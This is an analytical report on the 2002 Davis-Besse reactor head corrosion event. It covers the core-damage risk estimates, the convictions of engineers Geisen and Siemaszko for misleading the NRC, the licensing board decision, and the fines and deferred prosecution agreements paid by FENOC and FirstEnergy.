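| Debris that could block the sump | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| High-pressure pumps | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Cracked nozzles | 5 in 100,000 |
| Cracked nozzles and the cavity | 6 in 10,000 |
| All of these together | 6 in 1,000 |

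The sump and pump defects would have added little risk to a plant with a sound reactor head, because such a plant would hardly ever need to recirculate water from the floor. The cavity made recirculation far more likely to be needed, and the defects made it more likely to fail. The combined risk was about ten times that of the damaged head alone.

Some of that increase was not specific to Davis-Besse. Risk studies had long used a 1989 estimate that a sump had a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing. Research published in 2002 suggested that this was far too low for many American plants. When the analysts applied the newer research to a Davis-Besse sump without the extra paint and debris, but kept the damaged head and faulty pumps, they still got 2 to 4 in 1,000.

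The figure of 6 in 1,000 is approximate. Different assumptions about the head gave results from 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, and plausible assumptions about the sump gave 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The estimate may also be somewhat too high because it left out the possibility that operators would refill the storage tank.

They also recalculated the risk that the staff had considered before approving the delay, which was that a nozzle would break off within about six weeks. They got about 6 in a million, close to the staff's estimate at the time. The staff had reasonably estimated the danger they knew about, but that danger made up less than 1% of the total risk over a full year.

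### The red rating and the rank among other events

The NRC rates inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness. It rated the damage to the head red, the sump yellow and the pumps white. The later analysis supported the red rating, because the damage to the head alone had added more than 1 in 10,000 to the risk of core damage.

Inspectors normally rate each problem separately, so the three colours did not show the problems' combined effect. Another NRC programme assesses everything that was wrong at a plant at the same time, whether or not the operator was to blame, according to the agency's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). An event that adds at least 1 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage is a "significant precursor", the highest category, and the agency reports it to Congress. Davis-Besse's combined defects stayed in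 that category under all the alternative assumptions. The best estimate for the head alone would have been below the threshold.

When the preliminary analysis came out in September 2004, the NRC (2004) counted 18 significant events since 1979. Four had higher estimates than the 2002 event at Davis-Besse: the Three Mile Island accident, a loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in 1985, a damaged heat exchanger at Brunswick in 1981 and an unavailable high-pressure pump at Shearon Harris in 1991. Two others had about the same estimate. Luis Reyes (2005) confirmed the final figure in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* and reported no other significant events in the next three fiscal years.

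Three other events since Three Mile Island had higher estimated chances of core damage, so by that measure the ranking does not support GAO's description of the corrosion as the industry's most serious safety issue since that accident. GAO wrote before the NRC published its ranking, and emphasised the damage to a vital barrier. The NRC's later description, "one of the most serious nuclear safety events in United States history", is easier to defend.

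Davis-Besse was much closer to losing coolant through its reactor head than to melting its fuel. The NRC's figures support the view that the back-up systems would probably have prevented a meltdown. They imply about a five in six chance of avoiding core damage even after a large break, and about a 97 per cent chance across breaks of all sizes.

A meltdown would not necessarily have released much radioactivity, because the containment building was intact. The NRC told the press in 2004 that the building "and other safety systems" could have protected the public. But the precursor analysis did not estimate the chance of a release. In the most likely meltdown scenario, the clogged sump would also have disabled the containment sprays.

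## Why were two engineers convicted, and why did another tribunal clear one of them?

Juries in Toledo convicted David Geisen in October 2007 and Andrew Siemaszko in August 2008 of deceiving the NRC about the inspections at Davis-Besse. The main question in both trials was what each man had known and intended, more than whether FENOC's letters were accurate. In August 2009, a majority of a licensing board, a panel of judges within the NRC, found that the agency's staff had not shown that Geisen knew the statements were false.

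The jury could convict Geisen if he had known the truth or had deliberately avoided learning it, and its verdict did not reveal which it believed. The board's decision to clear him therefore did not necessarily contradict the verdict, even though the board applied a standard of proof that was easier to meet.

### What prosecutors had to prove

Section 1001 covers both false statements and concealment. For a false statement, the government must prove five things beyond reasonable doubt, which the appeals court listed in the Geisen opinion that the NRC attached to its filing:

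1. The defendant made a statement.
2. The statement was false or fraudulent.
3. It was material, meaning that it could influence the agency's decision.
4. The defendant made it knowingly and willfully.
5. It concerned something within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

The fourth element requires that the defendant knew the statement was false and intended to deceive. Geisen conceded only the fifth element in his appeal, but most of the argument was about the fourth. Prosecutors also relied on Section 2 of the same title, which applies to people who cause someone else to commit a crime, so an engineer could be guilty over a letter that the site vice president had signed.

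Concealment means covering up a material fact by a trick, scheme or device. A writer who leaves out something they had a legal duty to disclose can be guilty even if every sentence in their letter is true. The NRC's bulletin and accuracy rule gave FENOC such a duty.

The grand jury's first count was for concealment throughout autumn 2001. It listed ten episodes, starting with the first serial letter and including a presentation to FENOC's own review board. The grand jury alleged that most of the ten also involved false statements, so the two offences overlapped. The other four counts each dealt with one of the later letters.

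An appeals court must uphold a conviction on a count if the evidence supports any one of its allegations, which made these convictions hard to overturn. But a guilty verdict on a count with five allegedly false statements does not show which of them the jurors thought the defendant knew to be false.

### Deliberate ignorance

A defendant can't escape conviction by refusing to look at evidence that would confirm a crime. The trial judge, David Katz, told the jury that it could convict Geisen on this basis only if Geisen had been "aware of a high probability" that the submissions hid material facts or included false statements, and had deliberately closed his eyes to it. Katz warned that carelessness, negligence or foolishness "is not the same as knowledge and is not enough to convict".

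A manager is deliberately ignorant if they strongly suspect that a figure is wrong and avoid asking because the answer would be unwelcome. A manager who passes on a wrong figure without any reason to doubt it is at most careless.

Prosecutors gave three examples of Geisen avoiding the facts. He compiled the 11 October slide, on which FENOC claimed to have verified every nozzle, before Siemaszko had finished reviewing the tapes. He could not recall speaking "face-to-face" with Siemaszko about the claim that crews had viewed 65 nozzles in 1996. He also wrote the photograph captions from memory of earlier conversations.

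A careless manager would also do all three. They suggest deliberate ignorance only if Geisen already had strong reasons to think the claims were wrong, so the case still depended on what he had read and seen.

Geisen argued on appeal that the deliberate ignorance instruction had invited the jury to convict him of negligence, because so much of the evidence was about poor checking. He also argued that it was illogical for the government to claim both that he knew the truth and that he had avoided learning it. The appeals court answered the first argument by citing Katz's warning about carelessness. On the second, it followed an earlier ruling that giving this instruction without supporting evidence is harmless if there is enough evidence of actual knowledge. Jurors are presumed to follow instructions, so without proof of deliberate ignorance, they must have convicted him for actually knowing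 the truth.

An appeals court can uphold a verdict on that reasoning, but the reasoning gives little indication of how the jurors decided. The court thought the evidence supported both grounds, so the jurors could have convicted on either one.

### The colleagues who made agreements

Prosecutors charged only three people. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who had run the 1996 inspection, signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which the Department of Justice announced in January 2006 along with the company's own agreement and the indictment. Three other employees also signed such agreements, apparently Dale Miller, a colleague named Wuokko, and Geisen's supervisor, Steven Moffitt. The appeals judges identified those three and Goyal as the government witnesses who had negotiated with prosecutors.

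The government had offered Geisen an agreement as well, but he refused it. To avoid indictment, he would have had to admit that he "knowingly and deliberately caused false representations" to the NRC between 3 September and 28 November 2001, cooperate in related cases, and let prosecutors use his admissions against him if he broke the agreement.

Moffitt testified for the government, but he had first been a target of the investigation, which he described to the jury as "like, target of hunting". He met prosecutors at least twice in 2005 under an agreement about how they could use what he told them. They then reclassified him as a "subject", a less serious status.

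Four witnesses therefore had an interest in satisfying the prosecutors. The jury knew this and could take it into account. But much of the evidence against Geisen was in emails, reports and letters from the time, so it did not depend on the witnesses' word.

### What Geisen knew

By 2001 Geisen had worked at the plant for 13 years. He represented it in the group of companies that owned Babcock & Wilcox reactors and gave several presentations on nozzle cracking that spring. Goyal had told him and others by email that cleaning the head should be "a top priority" and that Davis-Besse was the only reactor of its design without access doors for cleaning it.

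The evidence about the 2000 outage was strong. The better evidence was Goyal's memorandum of June 2001, which Geisen approved and which the appeals court read as showing that significant deposits remained after the outage. Geisen had also read Siemaszko's report on the deposits before lifting the hold on the reactor. The court thought this showed that he knew the cleaning was incomplete, but by itself it is weak evidence, because he lifted the hold on the promise of a cleaning that plant records later wrongly showed as done.

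Greg Gibbs, a consultant preparing for the next outage, had watched the cleaning tapes from 2000 and seen acid packed solid up to the insulation in some places near the top of the head. Geisen told an NRC investigator that some time after 11 October 2001 he had read a report by Gibbs describing deposits "of considerable depth". If he had read it before FENOC sent the NRC his caption about "the extent of boron buildup on the head" on 30 October, he knew the caption was wrong when it was sent. Reading it later would not show that he knew this, but would still be relevant to anything he told the agency afterwards.

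It is less clear whether Geisen knew that the 1996 inspection had been incomplete. He had known about the general problem of access, but the prosecution's most direct evidence that he knew about the 1996 inspection was testimony from John Martin, a former NRC investigator who had interviewed him in 2002. Relying on handwritten notes, Martin testified that Geisen said he had watched the inspection videos in August 2001 to prepare for dealing with the NRC. Anyone who watched the 1996 tape would have heard its narration, which FENOC told the NRC did not exist.

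Geisen denied at trial that he had reviewed the tapes before writing the captions. The jury had to choose between his memory and Martin's notes. The investigator's account of the interview also recorded that Geisen had watched "portions" of the tapes in early October. Someone who had seen only portions might not have realised how many nozzles were missing, though he would probably have noticed the narration.

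Geisen argued that a manager has to rely on people with first-hand knowledge, and that he had done so in good faith. He accused prosecutors of attributing to him everything the company knew, as well as its reasons for wanting a delay. This is a serious argument for the first letter, which he had only reviewed. It is weaker for the captions, because he wrote them himself without consulting the engineers who had carried out the inspections. The appeals court called the count based on the letter containing the captions "perhaps the strongest" against him.

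### Two juries, five counts

Geisen and Cook asked for a trial separate from Siemaszko's, and Katz agreed. After three days of deliberation, their jury acquitted Cook but reached only a partial verdict on Geisen. Katz urged the jurors to keep trying, and they then convicted Geisen on three counts. A second jury convicted Siemaszko the following summer.

| Count | Geisen | Siemaszko | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
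| 1. Concealment, September to November 2001 | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| 2. Serial 2735, with the nozzle table | Not convicted | Guilty | Not guilty |
| 3. Serial 2741, with the risk analysis | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| 4. Serial 2744, with the photographs | Guilty | Not guilty | Not charged |
| 5. Serial 2745, with a further risk analysis | Not convicted | Guilty | Not guilty |

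The verdicts partly match who wrote what. Only Geisen was convicted over the letter with his captions, and only Siemaszko over the letter that first included his table. The jury acquitted Cook, who had relied on the engineers for the first letter and had cut a false figure from a draft. It gave no reasons, but it may well have concluded that he believed what he was told.

It is harder to explain why Geisen's jury convicted him over serial 2741 but not serial 2735, since FENOC made the same claims about 1996 in both. The count for serial 2741 also included a claim about how thoroughly crews had cleaned the head in 2000, and the evidence that Geisen knew the truth was stronger for 2000 than for 1996. Perhaps that persuaded the jury, or perhaps the convictions were a compromise after a deadlock.

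Katz refused to overturn the verdict, but called it "a close case". He thought the evidence as a whole, including Geisen's own testimony, was sufficient. Geisen received three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service, and could not work in the nuclear industry while on probation.

The appeals court upheld all three convictions in July 2010. In this kind of appeal, judges resolve every conflict in the testimony in the government's favour and ask only whether any reasonable jury could have convicted, so the court did not decide for itself whether Geisen was telling the truth. Geisen then sought review by the Supreme Court. The government opposed his request, and the Supreme Court did not take the case.

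### The offer the jury never heard about

One of the three appeals judges, Gilbert Merritt, wanted to give Geisen a new trial. He accepted that there was enough evidence to convict Geisen. But he objected that Katz had let four prosecution witnesses describe their negotiations with the government, and had not let Geisen tell the jury that he had turned down the same deal.

Merritt thought the jury could have taken Geisen's refusal of the offer as a sign that he believed he had done nothing wrong, since an innocent person is more likely to refuse to confess. He thought the offer would also have shown that prosecutors had been willing to treat Geisen like the four witnesses. Without that information, the jurors might have assumed that Geisen was on trial because he was guiltier than the witnesses.

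Katz had excluded the evidence because Geisen could have refused for many reasons. Signing would have damaged his prospects of working in the industry, and his lawyers might have told him that the government's case was weak. Prosecutors would have wanted to question him about that advice, much of which was confidential. The other two appeals judges thought excluding the evidence was within Katz's discretion. They also distinguished the case from one in New York, in which a defendant had rejected full immunity, because a deferred prosecution agreement leaves some risk of conviction.

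The majority was more persuasive on Merritt's first point, because a guilty man who expected to win at trial might also have refused to sign a confession that would end his career. But its answer did not address his second point. The jury could have learned that Geisen had received the same offer without hearing why he refused it, and in a close case this might have mattered to at least one juror.

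### Was Siemaszko a scapegoat?

Siemaszko's supporters argued that he had pressed for the head to be cleaned and that FENOC then made him a scapegoat. The plant's records support the first claim, showing that he put the hold on the reactor in 2000 and asked for larger openings in 2001.

He had also joined the plant only in 1999, according to *Nuclear Regs, False Statements, and Boric Acid Corrosion*, so he had not been there for the 1996 and 1998 inspections. He still had to describe both for the NRC, and he added the 1996 results to the table on Geisen's instructions. On appeal, he argued that any errors arose because he lacked the skills and guidance to complete the table, and that incompetence is not a crime.

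The appeals court ruled against Siemaszko in a separate opinion by Julia Gibbons, who also wrote the majority opinion in Geisen's case. According to Gibbons, Siemaszko argued that the evidence was insufficient and that prosecutors had in effect changed the charges during the trial. The court found that he was the source of the claim that the inspections had followed the plant's procedure for acid corrosion, and he admitted that they had not. It held him responsible for the claim in the second letter even though FENOC had copied it from its first letter. The court also found enough evidence that he knew the 1996 inspection had not covered the entire head and that the tape did have narration. Katz had called some of the testimony against him "damning".

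Siemaszko's efforts to have the head cleaned therefore helped him less in court than they might have in public. They showed that he had taken the problem seriously in 2000, but also that he knew how bad it was. He had written that acid prevented a proper inspection, so he could hardly claim not to know this a year later, when he wrote in a draft that 95 per cent of the nozzles had been inspected.

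The appeals court acknowledged that his part in the final letter, serial 2745, was "considerably less direct" than in the earlier ones, but it upheld that conviction too. Claims Journal's *Jury* (2008) reported that he had faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Katz sentenced him to three years' probation and a $4,500 fine, and barred him from nuclear work during that time unless his probation officer approved.

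The word "scapegoat" fits better as a complaint about who else escaped punishment. Nobody senior to Geisen was indicted. Moffitt made a deal, and Guy Campbell, who had sworn to the letters' accuracy, was not among the four witnesses with deals. There may have been good reason not to charge Campbell, since he relied on his staff's signatures and prosecutors would have had to prove he knew the letters were inaccurate. But the requirement to prove knowledge tends to protect senior people, who are further from the facts, and it exposes an engineer who examined the head and wrote down what he saw.

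### The bans and the licensing board

The criminal cases ran alongside the NRC's own proceedings, and the two often interfered with each other. The agency had ordered Siemaszko out of licensed nuclear work in April 2005, but he asked for a hearing. According to the NRC (2006), his request delayed the ban until the hearing process ended. The NRC staff asked to suspend the hearing until the criminal case was over.

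Geisen's ban took effect immediately, on 4 January 2006, so a delay would harm him more. The staff wanted to postpone his hearing too. A licensing board refused in May, and the staff took the dispute to the agency's commissioners, according to an order that July (NRC, 2006). The NRC's *Order (Deferring Geisen Deposition Pendente Lite)* (2006) postponed a deposition that the staff wanted Geisen to give in the cases against Miller and Moffitt, which the same judges were handling.

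When the two sides made their final written arguments about Geisen's ban in January 2009, a jury had already convicted him and he was on probation. The staff argued that the conviction should count heavily. Under a doctrine called collateral estoppel, a party cannot reopen a question that a court has already decided against them. If the jury had decided that Geisen knew the statements were false, the board would have had to accept that finding.

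In November 2008, the staff had asked the board to apply the doctrine. On 31 December, the board sent the staff questions about the request and about due process (NRC, 2009). The staff's lawyers relied on the doctrine again in *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Clark, Ghasemian and Sexton, 2009) and in a later brief.

The board evidently did not consider itself bound, because it set the ban aside on 28 August 2009. Its members were Michael Farrar, who chaired it, Roy Hawkens and Nicholas Trikouros. Two of the three concluded that the staff had not shown even that Geisen's knowledge was more likely than not.

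### Can both decisions be right?

A conviction usually settles the same question in a later civil case, because prosecutors have already met a higher standard of proof. In Geisen's case, however, it was unclear which question the jury had answered. NRC rules allow a ban like his only if the person deliberately gave the agency information he knew to be incomplete or inaccurate. The jury could have convicted him for deliberately avoiding the truth, without finding that he knew the information was wrong. If the board had to decide whether he actually knew, the two decisions do not contradict each other.

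The two outcomes may also reflect a disagreement about the evidence. The jury and the board heard separate cases, at least a year apart, and could have formed different impressions of Geisen or of the investigators' account of his interview. Much of the evidence was circumstantial and open to more than one reading. The trial judge thought the case was close, the jury could not agree for a time, and the board was divided.

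The jurors deliberated in private and gave only a verdict, so they never had to agree on which document or conversation had shown Geisen the truth. The licensing board had to explain its findings in writing, which required two of its members to set out what they thought he knew. That doesn't make the board more likely to be right.

The appeals court had decided only whether a reasonable jury could convict, so its judgment did not settle the matter either. The court ruled while the commissioners were considering the staff's appeal against the board's decision. Geisen's lawyers told the commissioners about the ruling on 21 July 2010 and argued about its relevance. The staff objected to most of that argument and attached the full opinion. The commissioners therefore knew that the court had affirmed the conviction when they upheld the board's decision on 27 August.

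Geisen then asked the government to pay more than $250,000 of his legal costs. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), the same three-member board that had cleared him refused. It held that the law on legal costs did not cover this type of case. It would have refused even if the law had applied, because the staff's position had been "substantially justified", which here means roughly that it had a reasonable basis.

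The application also showed that FENOC had agreed to cover Geisen's legal costs. The staff argued that he could not reclaim money his former employer had spent, but the board did not decide the question.

The board's decision to clear him had little practical effect. He had already served more than three and a half years of the NRC's five-year ban, which would have ended in January 2011. If his probation ran from his sentencing in May 2008, the court's restriction kept him out of the industry until May 2011.

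The commissioners seem to have recognised that running enforcement actions alongside federal prosecutions had caused problems. A week after upholding the board, they told the agency's lawyers to review how the two affect each other and whether the agency's policies needed to change (Vietti-Cook (2010), in *Staff Requirements*).

### True but misleading statements after 2025

In March 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed a similar law in *Thompson v. United States*. Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, had taken out three bank loans totaling $219,000. After the bank failed, he disputed the amount he owed and said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. A jury convicted him under Section 1014 of title 18, which prohibits false statements made to influence certain financial institutions and agencies. The justices ruled unanimously that the section does not cover statements that are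 misleading but true. They sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether a jury could have found that Thompson's statements were false.

The ruling does not directly apply to Section 1001, the law used against Geisen and Siemaszko. But Section 1001 also uses the word "false", so defendants will probably argue that it has the same meaning there. However, Section 1001 also covers "fraudulent" statements and concealment, which the part of Section 1014 that the court interpreted does not mention.

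Most of the Davis-Besse convictions would probably stand under the narrower meaning. The claims about a complete inspection in 1996 and a tape without narration were false in any sense, as were the captions in which Geisen called the photographs "representative."

If *Thompson* applied, the claim in serial 2741 about cleaning the head in 2000 would be more vulnerable. FENOC claimed only that crews had cleaned the head "to the extent possible" and had aimed to get it clean. That may have been literally true. The appeals court called the claim "materially misleading", which would no longer be enough for a conviction under *Thompson*. The conviction on that count could still stand on the other statements in it.

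Prosecutors would now have more reason to treat the first letter as concealment, as they did in 2006. Its wording about access and deposits was literally accurate but hid how much of the reactor head the crews had not seen. To convict someone over such wording today, prosecutors would need to prove that the person had a duty to disclose the missing facts and deliberately withheld them. The NRC's own accuracy rule requires no proof of intent.

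## What did the company pay, and how did that compare with what it gained?

FENOC paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC in 2005 and $28 million under its agreement with the Justice Department in 2006. The $28 million was close to the value of the electricity Davis-Besse generated during the 47-day delay. The outage cost far more than both penalties combined, at about $589 million in replacement power and maintenance alone.

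### The NRC's fine

On 21 April 2005, in the NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), a notice to FENOC's president, the agency divided its fine among five violations.

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor with coolant leaking through its pressure boundary, May 2000 to February 2002 | $5,000,000 |
| Keeping records that wrongly described the head as clean and fully inspected | $110,000 |
| Restarting in 2000 without finding the source of the acid | $110,000 |
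| Not completing the cleaning and inspection that the plant's own procedure required | $110,000 |
| Giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate answers to Bulletin 2001-01 | $120,000 |

Only about 2 per cent of the fine, $120,000, was for misleading the agency in the autumn of 2001. The NRC put that violation in its most serious category and gave FENOC no credit for finding or correcting the problem. This would normally have doubled the penalty to $240,000, but the maximum was $120,000 per violation per day.

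The fine for the leak was far larger because every day of operation with the leak counted toward it. The NRC could have fined FENOC about $75 million for the whole period, but it chose a fifteenth of that, or about $5 million. It considered how serious the violation was, how many chances FENOC had missed to correct it, and what the company had gained by running the plant. It also noted how much the outage had already cost FENOC, and said it meant the fine to deter rather than punish.

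It was reasonable for the NRC to consider the company's losses, but doing so gives operators that allow more damage a stronger argument for a smaller fine, because their plants are likely to stay shut longer.

FENOC paid without contesting the amount. In its reply to the NRC, the company admitted many of the violations but declined to address whether they were wilful, because the formal notice did not allege that they were.

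The NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) described the fine as the largest the agency had ever proposed. The previous record was a $2.1 million fine against the operators of the Millstone plant in Connecticut in 1997, according to Fox News' *Record fine mulled for Ohio nuke plant*. In March 2026 an NRC fact sheet still called the Davis-Besse fine the largest in the agency's history.

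### The agreement with prosecutors

The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) required FENOC to pay the $28 million. FENOC sent $23.65 million to the US Treasury and spent the other $4.35 million on community projects in northern Ohio, including a wildlife refuge, a hiking trail, emergency communications and energy-efficient housing. It could not deduct any of the money from its taxes or recover it through electricity rates. If it publicised the projects, it had to disclose that it was paying for them under an agreement with prosecutors.

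The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported that this was the largest penalty in US nuclear history, a record the NRC's own fine had held until then. The record may no longer stand, because FENOC's parent company agreed in 2021 to a penalty eight times as large, though for bribery rather than a safety offence.

Prosecutors did not charge FENOC, and the company did not plead guilty, although EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* called the deal a plea agreement. FENOC admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. It also accepted a statement of facts that listed false claims in four of the five serial letters, all except serial 2744, the letter with the photographs.

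If FENOC had broken the agreement, prosecutors could have charged it and used the statement of facts as evidence. If they prosecuted individuals, the company had to give them summaries of its interviews with witnesses. It also had to disown within 48 hours any statement by its lawyers or employees that contradicted the agreed facts. These obligations ended on 31 December 2006, less than a year after the signing.

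### What the delay was worth

The Justice Department announced that the penalty "reflects the revenue that FENOC realized" by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. The agreement contains no calculation, but FirstEnergy's financial reports allow a rough check. When Davis-Besse was shut down, FirstEnergy had to buy electricity to replace what the plant would have produced. It spent $196 million on this in 2003, or about $540,000 a day. At that rate, the 47 days from 31 December 2001 to 16 February 2002 were worth:

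47 × $540,000 ≈ $25 million

In early 2004 the company expected to pay $15 million to $20 million a month for replacement power. At that rate, the delay would have been worth $23 million to $31 million. Power prices may have been different in the winter of 2001, but $28 million is a plausible figure for the revenue. The NRC's $120,000 penalty for the false answers was equal to the cost of about five hours of replacement power at the 2004 rate.

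The company's gain was smaller than its revenue, however, because Davis-Besse had to shut down for refuelling anyway, and an earlier shutdown would have moved most of the lost production to a different month. According to the agreement, plant staff estimated in autumn 2001 that a combined inspection and refuelling would take 45 days if it started in January, compared with 34 days if it started at the end of March as planned. Most of the extra expense would have been replacement power. The agreement gives no dollar figure, but 11 more days at the 2003 rate would have cost about $6 million.

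That comparison assumes new fuel would have been available in January, but by late November FENOC was telling the NRC that it would not be. If the plant had shut down on 31 December and waited until mid-February to refuel, it would have lost the full 47 days. The delay was therefore worth between about $6 million and $31 million, depending on how FENOC would have handled an earlier shutdown. The Justice Department's penalty was near the top of that range, so it probably offset the whole gain, but it added little or nothing beyond that if the gain was about $28 million.

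### What the outage cost

FirstEnergy initially expected the outage to last two or three months and cost $15 million to $30 million, according to *Financial Impact of Nuclear Power Plants*, a business school case study (Allen, Simko and Cross, 2009). The outage lasted 26 months and cost $588.9 million. The company's 2002 and 2003 accounts and Statementdog's transcript of an earnings call (2004) show how the cost built up.

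| Period | Replacement power | Maintenance | Total expenses | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 120 | 115 | 235 | 63 |
| 2003 | 196 | 93 | 289 | 21 |
| January to March 2004 | – | – | 65 | – |
| **Total** | | | **589** | **84** |

*Millions of dollars. A dash means that no separate figure is available.*

The $589 million does not include capital spending, which probably covered most or all of the cost of the new reactor head. The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, reported an estimate of $50 million to $75 million for the replacement. With capital spending, the total comes to about $673 million. The Toledo Blade gave a figure of $605 million for the new head, other modifications and replacement power, but did not break it down.

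The expenses alone were almost 18 times the two penalties combined. The difference is smaller after tax, because the company could deduct the outage expenses but not the $28 million. The outage reduced profits by $138 million in 2002 and $170 million in 2003. The Vindicator's *FIRSTENERGY Nuke-plant woes cause earnings drop* reported a reduction of $38.3 million in the first quarter of 2004. The total, about $346 million, was still roughly ten times the penalties.

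Shareholders would have noticed the outage much more than the fines. In its annual report for 2004, FirstEnergy calculated that the outage cut its 2003 earnings by 56 cents a share, to $1.39. Shareholders also sued over the outage, and the company settled those cases together with claims about a regional blackout and restated accounts.

### Would these sums have deterred anyone?

At the press conference announcing the agreement, David Uhlmann, who headed the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, told reporters that "it does not pay to lie to the NRC". In hindsight that was true for FENOC, since the penalties of $33.45 million exceeded even the highest estimate of its gain. But a company deciding whether to mislead a regulator would also consider its chances of getting caught. If lying gains it $28 million and getting caught costs it $33.45 million, lying loses money on average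 only if the chance of paying the penalty is above:

28 ÷ 33.45 ≈ 84 per cent

With a gain of $6 million, the threshold falls to 18 per cent. No one at FENOC could have made either calculation in 2001, when the largest fine the NRC had imposed was $2.1 million. A fine of that size would not have outweighed even the $6 million gain, even if the company had been certain of paying it.

The chance of getting caught also depended on the condition of the reactor. Investigators compared the inspection tapes with FENOC's letters only after workers had found the cavity. If the inspection had found only a few cracked nozzles, FENOC might have repaired them and restarted the reactor, and the NRC would have had much less reason to recheck what the company had told it about 1996.

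The cost of the outage would probably have been a stronger deterrent if FENOC's managers had foreseen it, but nothing suggests that they did. Even after workers had found the hole, the company underestimated the cost by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. If the managers had seen even a 5 per cent chance that the delay would lead to a $589 million outage, the expected loss would have cancelled out a gain of $28 million.

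Another reason not to count the outage as a punishment for the false letters is that FENOC paid most of the bill because it had neglected the reactor head for years. If the cavity had been growing steadily since the late 1990s, as the company's first investigation concluded, an honest answer in September 2001 would have meant shutting down earlier and finding a slightly smaller hole, but the bill would have been much the same. The false letters would have added substantially to the cost only if Exponent was right that most of the steel was lost that autumn and winter.

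The prospect of a long outage should therefore encourage operators to maintain their plants, but it gives them little reason to be candid once they suspect a problem. It may even discourage candor, since a manager who fears that an inspection will close the plant for two years has more to gain by postponing it. The incentive to tell the truth has to come from the penalty for the false statement itself, which the NRC set at $120,000.

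### Who was not charged

Prosecutors charged an engineer, a manager and a contractor. The US attorney, Greg White, told reporters that the grand jury had looked at other people but that there was not enough evidence to indict more senior company officials. In January 2006 the NRC (2006) barred four people from work it regulated, including Prasoon Goyal for one year and David Geisen for five. It also barred the other two, apparently Steven Moffitt and Dale Miller, for five years, although neither faced criminal charges.

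Goyal's lighter treatment is hard to reconcile with the facts FENOC admitted. The agreement does not name him, but it describes how the engineer who ran the 1996 inspection reviewed and approved two letters containing false statements. He also assured the author of the company's risk analysis that the inspection had been as complete as the letters claimed.

Nobody at the NRC was disciplined either. Martin Virgilio, one of its senior officials, told the Toledo Blade that there was no need, because FirstEnergy had not been forthright with the agency.

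The $28 million was about 3 per cent of FirstEnergy's 2004 net income of $878 million. Dennis Kucinich, a Democratic congressman from Cleveland, said it was less than 1 per cent. He called it a "slap on the wrist" and wanted the NRC to revoke the plant's licence. He made a stronger point in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Since When Do Nuclear Companies Get Deferred Prosecution Agreements?* (2006), where he objected that blame should not stop with "a couple of mid-level managers and a consultant". The newsletter argued that deferred prosecution agreements, originally meant for juvenile delinquents, had become a way to shield large companies from criminal liability.

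Uhlmann defended the agreement by saying that FENOC was "not the same company that lied and misled regulators in 2001" and that prosecutors were confident the misconduct would not happen again. This claim had some basis, since FENOC had by then replaced the reactor head and spent two years under close NRC supervision. But Uhlmann's argument was about the company's future conduct and did not address Kucinich's demand that its top executives be held accountable too.

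### The bribery agreement of 2021

In July 2021 the parent company, FirstEnergy Corp., signed its own deferred prosecution agreement. It agreed to pay a $230 million penalty, half to the federal government and half to a state programme that helps people pay their utility bills (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*). FirstEnergy admitted paying millions of dollars to one public official and $4.3 million to another in return for help with nuclear legislation and other company priorities. *FirstEnergy charged with fraud, agrees to $230 million fine* (Nuclear News, 2021) reported that the scheme was meant to secure state subsidies for Davis-Besse and another Ohio plant, Perry.

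This time prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to commit fraud, but offered to dismiss the charge if FirstEnergy kept to the agreement. Newsday reported that FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and a former senior vice president, Michael Dowling, were also under indictment in the case and awaiting trial in November 2025. Both had pleaded not guilty.

The bribery shows that the 2006 penalty did not keep the wider company out of serious crime, and that Uhlmann's confidence in FENOC's culture could not be extended to its parent company. It can't show whether the penalty made FENOC more truthful with the NRC, because the offence was different, it took place more than a decade later, and nobody knows what either company would have done without the earlier agreement.

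A smaller case from the same period resembles Davis-Besse more closely. In December 2022 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $3.86 million for not being open with Federal Energy Regulatory Commission auditors about the money behind the bribery scheme, according to RadWaste Monitor's *Perry, Davis-Besse scandal stings FirstEnergy again with new FERC fine* (2023). This dated back to 2015, nine years after FENOC paid $28 million for deceiving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

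## Did schedule and cost pressure cause the false reports?

For a decade, pressure to keep Davis-Besse running affected how its managers treated the vessel head, and it gave FENOC a motive to mislead the NRC in the autumn of 2001. It is harder to establish that this pressure caused the false statements, because most companies with similar reactors met the NRC's deadline, and people at Davis-Besse who faced the same schedule behaved very differently.

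Schedule and cost pressure could have led to false statements even if nobody decided to lie. Managers could postpone work that would have revealed a problem, or allow too little time for checking. Engineers could settle on the explanation that let the plant keep running. Staff could pass on only the information that supported the date their managers wanted, and senior people could sign letters without knowing what had been left out.

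### December or April

Steven Moffitt, the plant's director of technical services, testified that "December versus April became this issue of great discussion" after the NRC's call of 28 September. The appeals court quoted this testimony in the opinion attached to the NRC's *Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice of Material Development* (2010). Moffitt called the consequences of an early shutdown "quite severe". He said that stopping several months before the end of a fuel cycle would mean running without a "full tank of gas", which he thought could have effects for decades, and that new fuel might not be available. He also mentioned cost, an outage over Christmas, morale, radiation exposure and the staff's "own sense of confidence".

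Only some of these concerns were about money, and avoiding extra radiation exposure was a legitimate safety aim. But the NRC had asked whether the reactor would keep meeting the regulations, and none of these concerns was relevant to that question. FENOC therefore had to argue its case using technical arguments about its past inspections instead of its real reasons for waiting.

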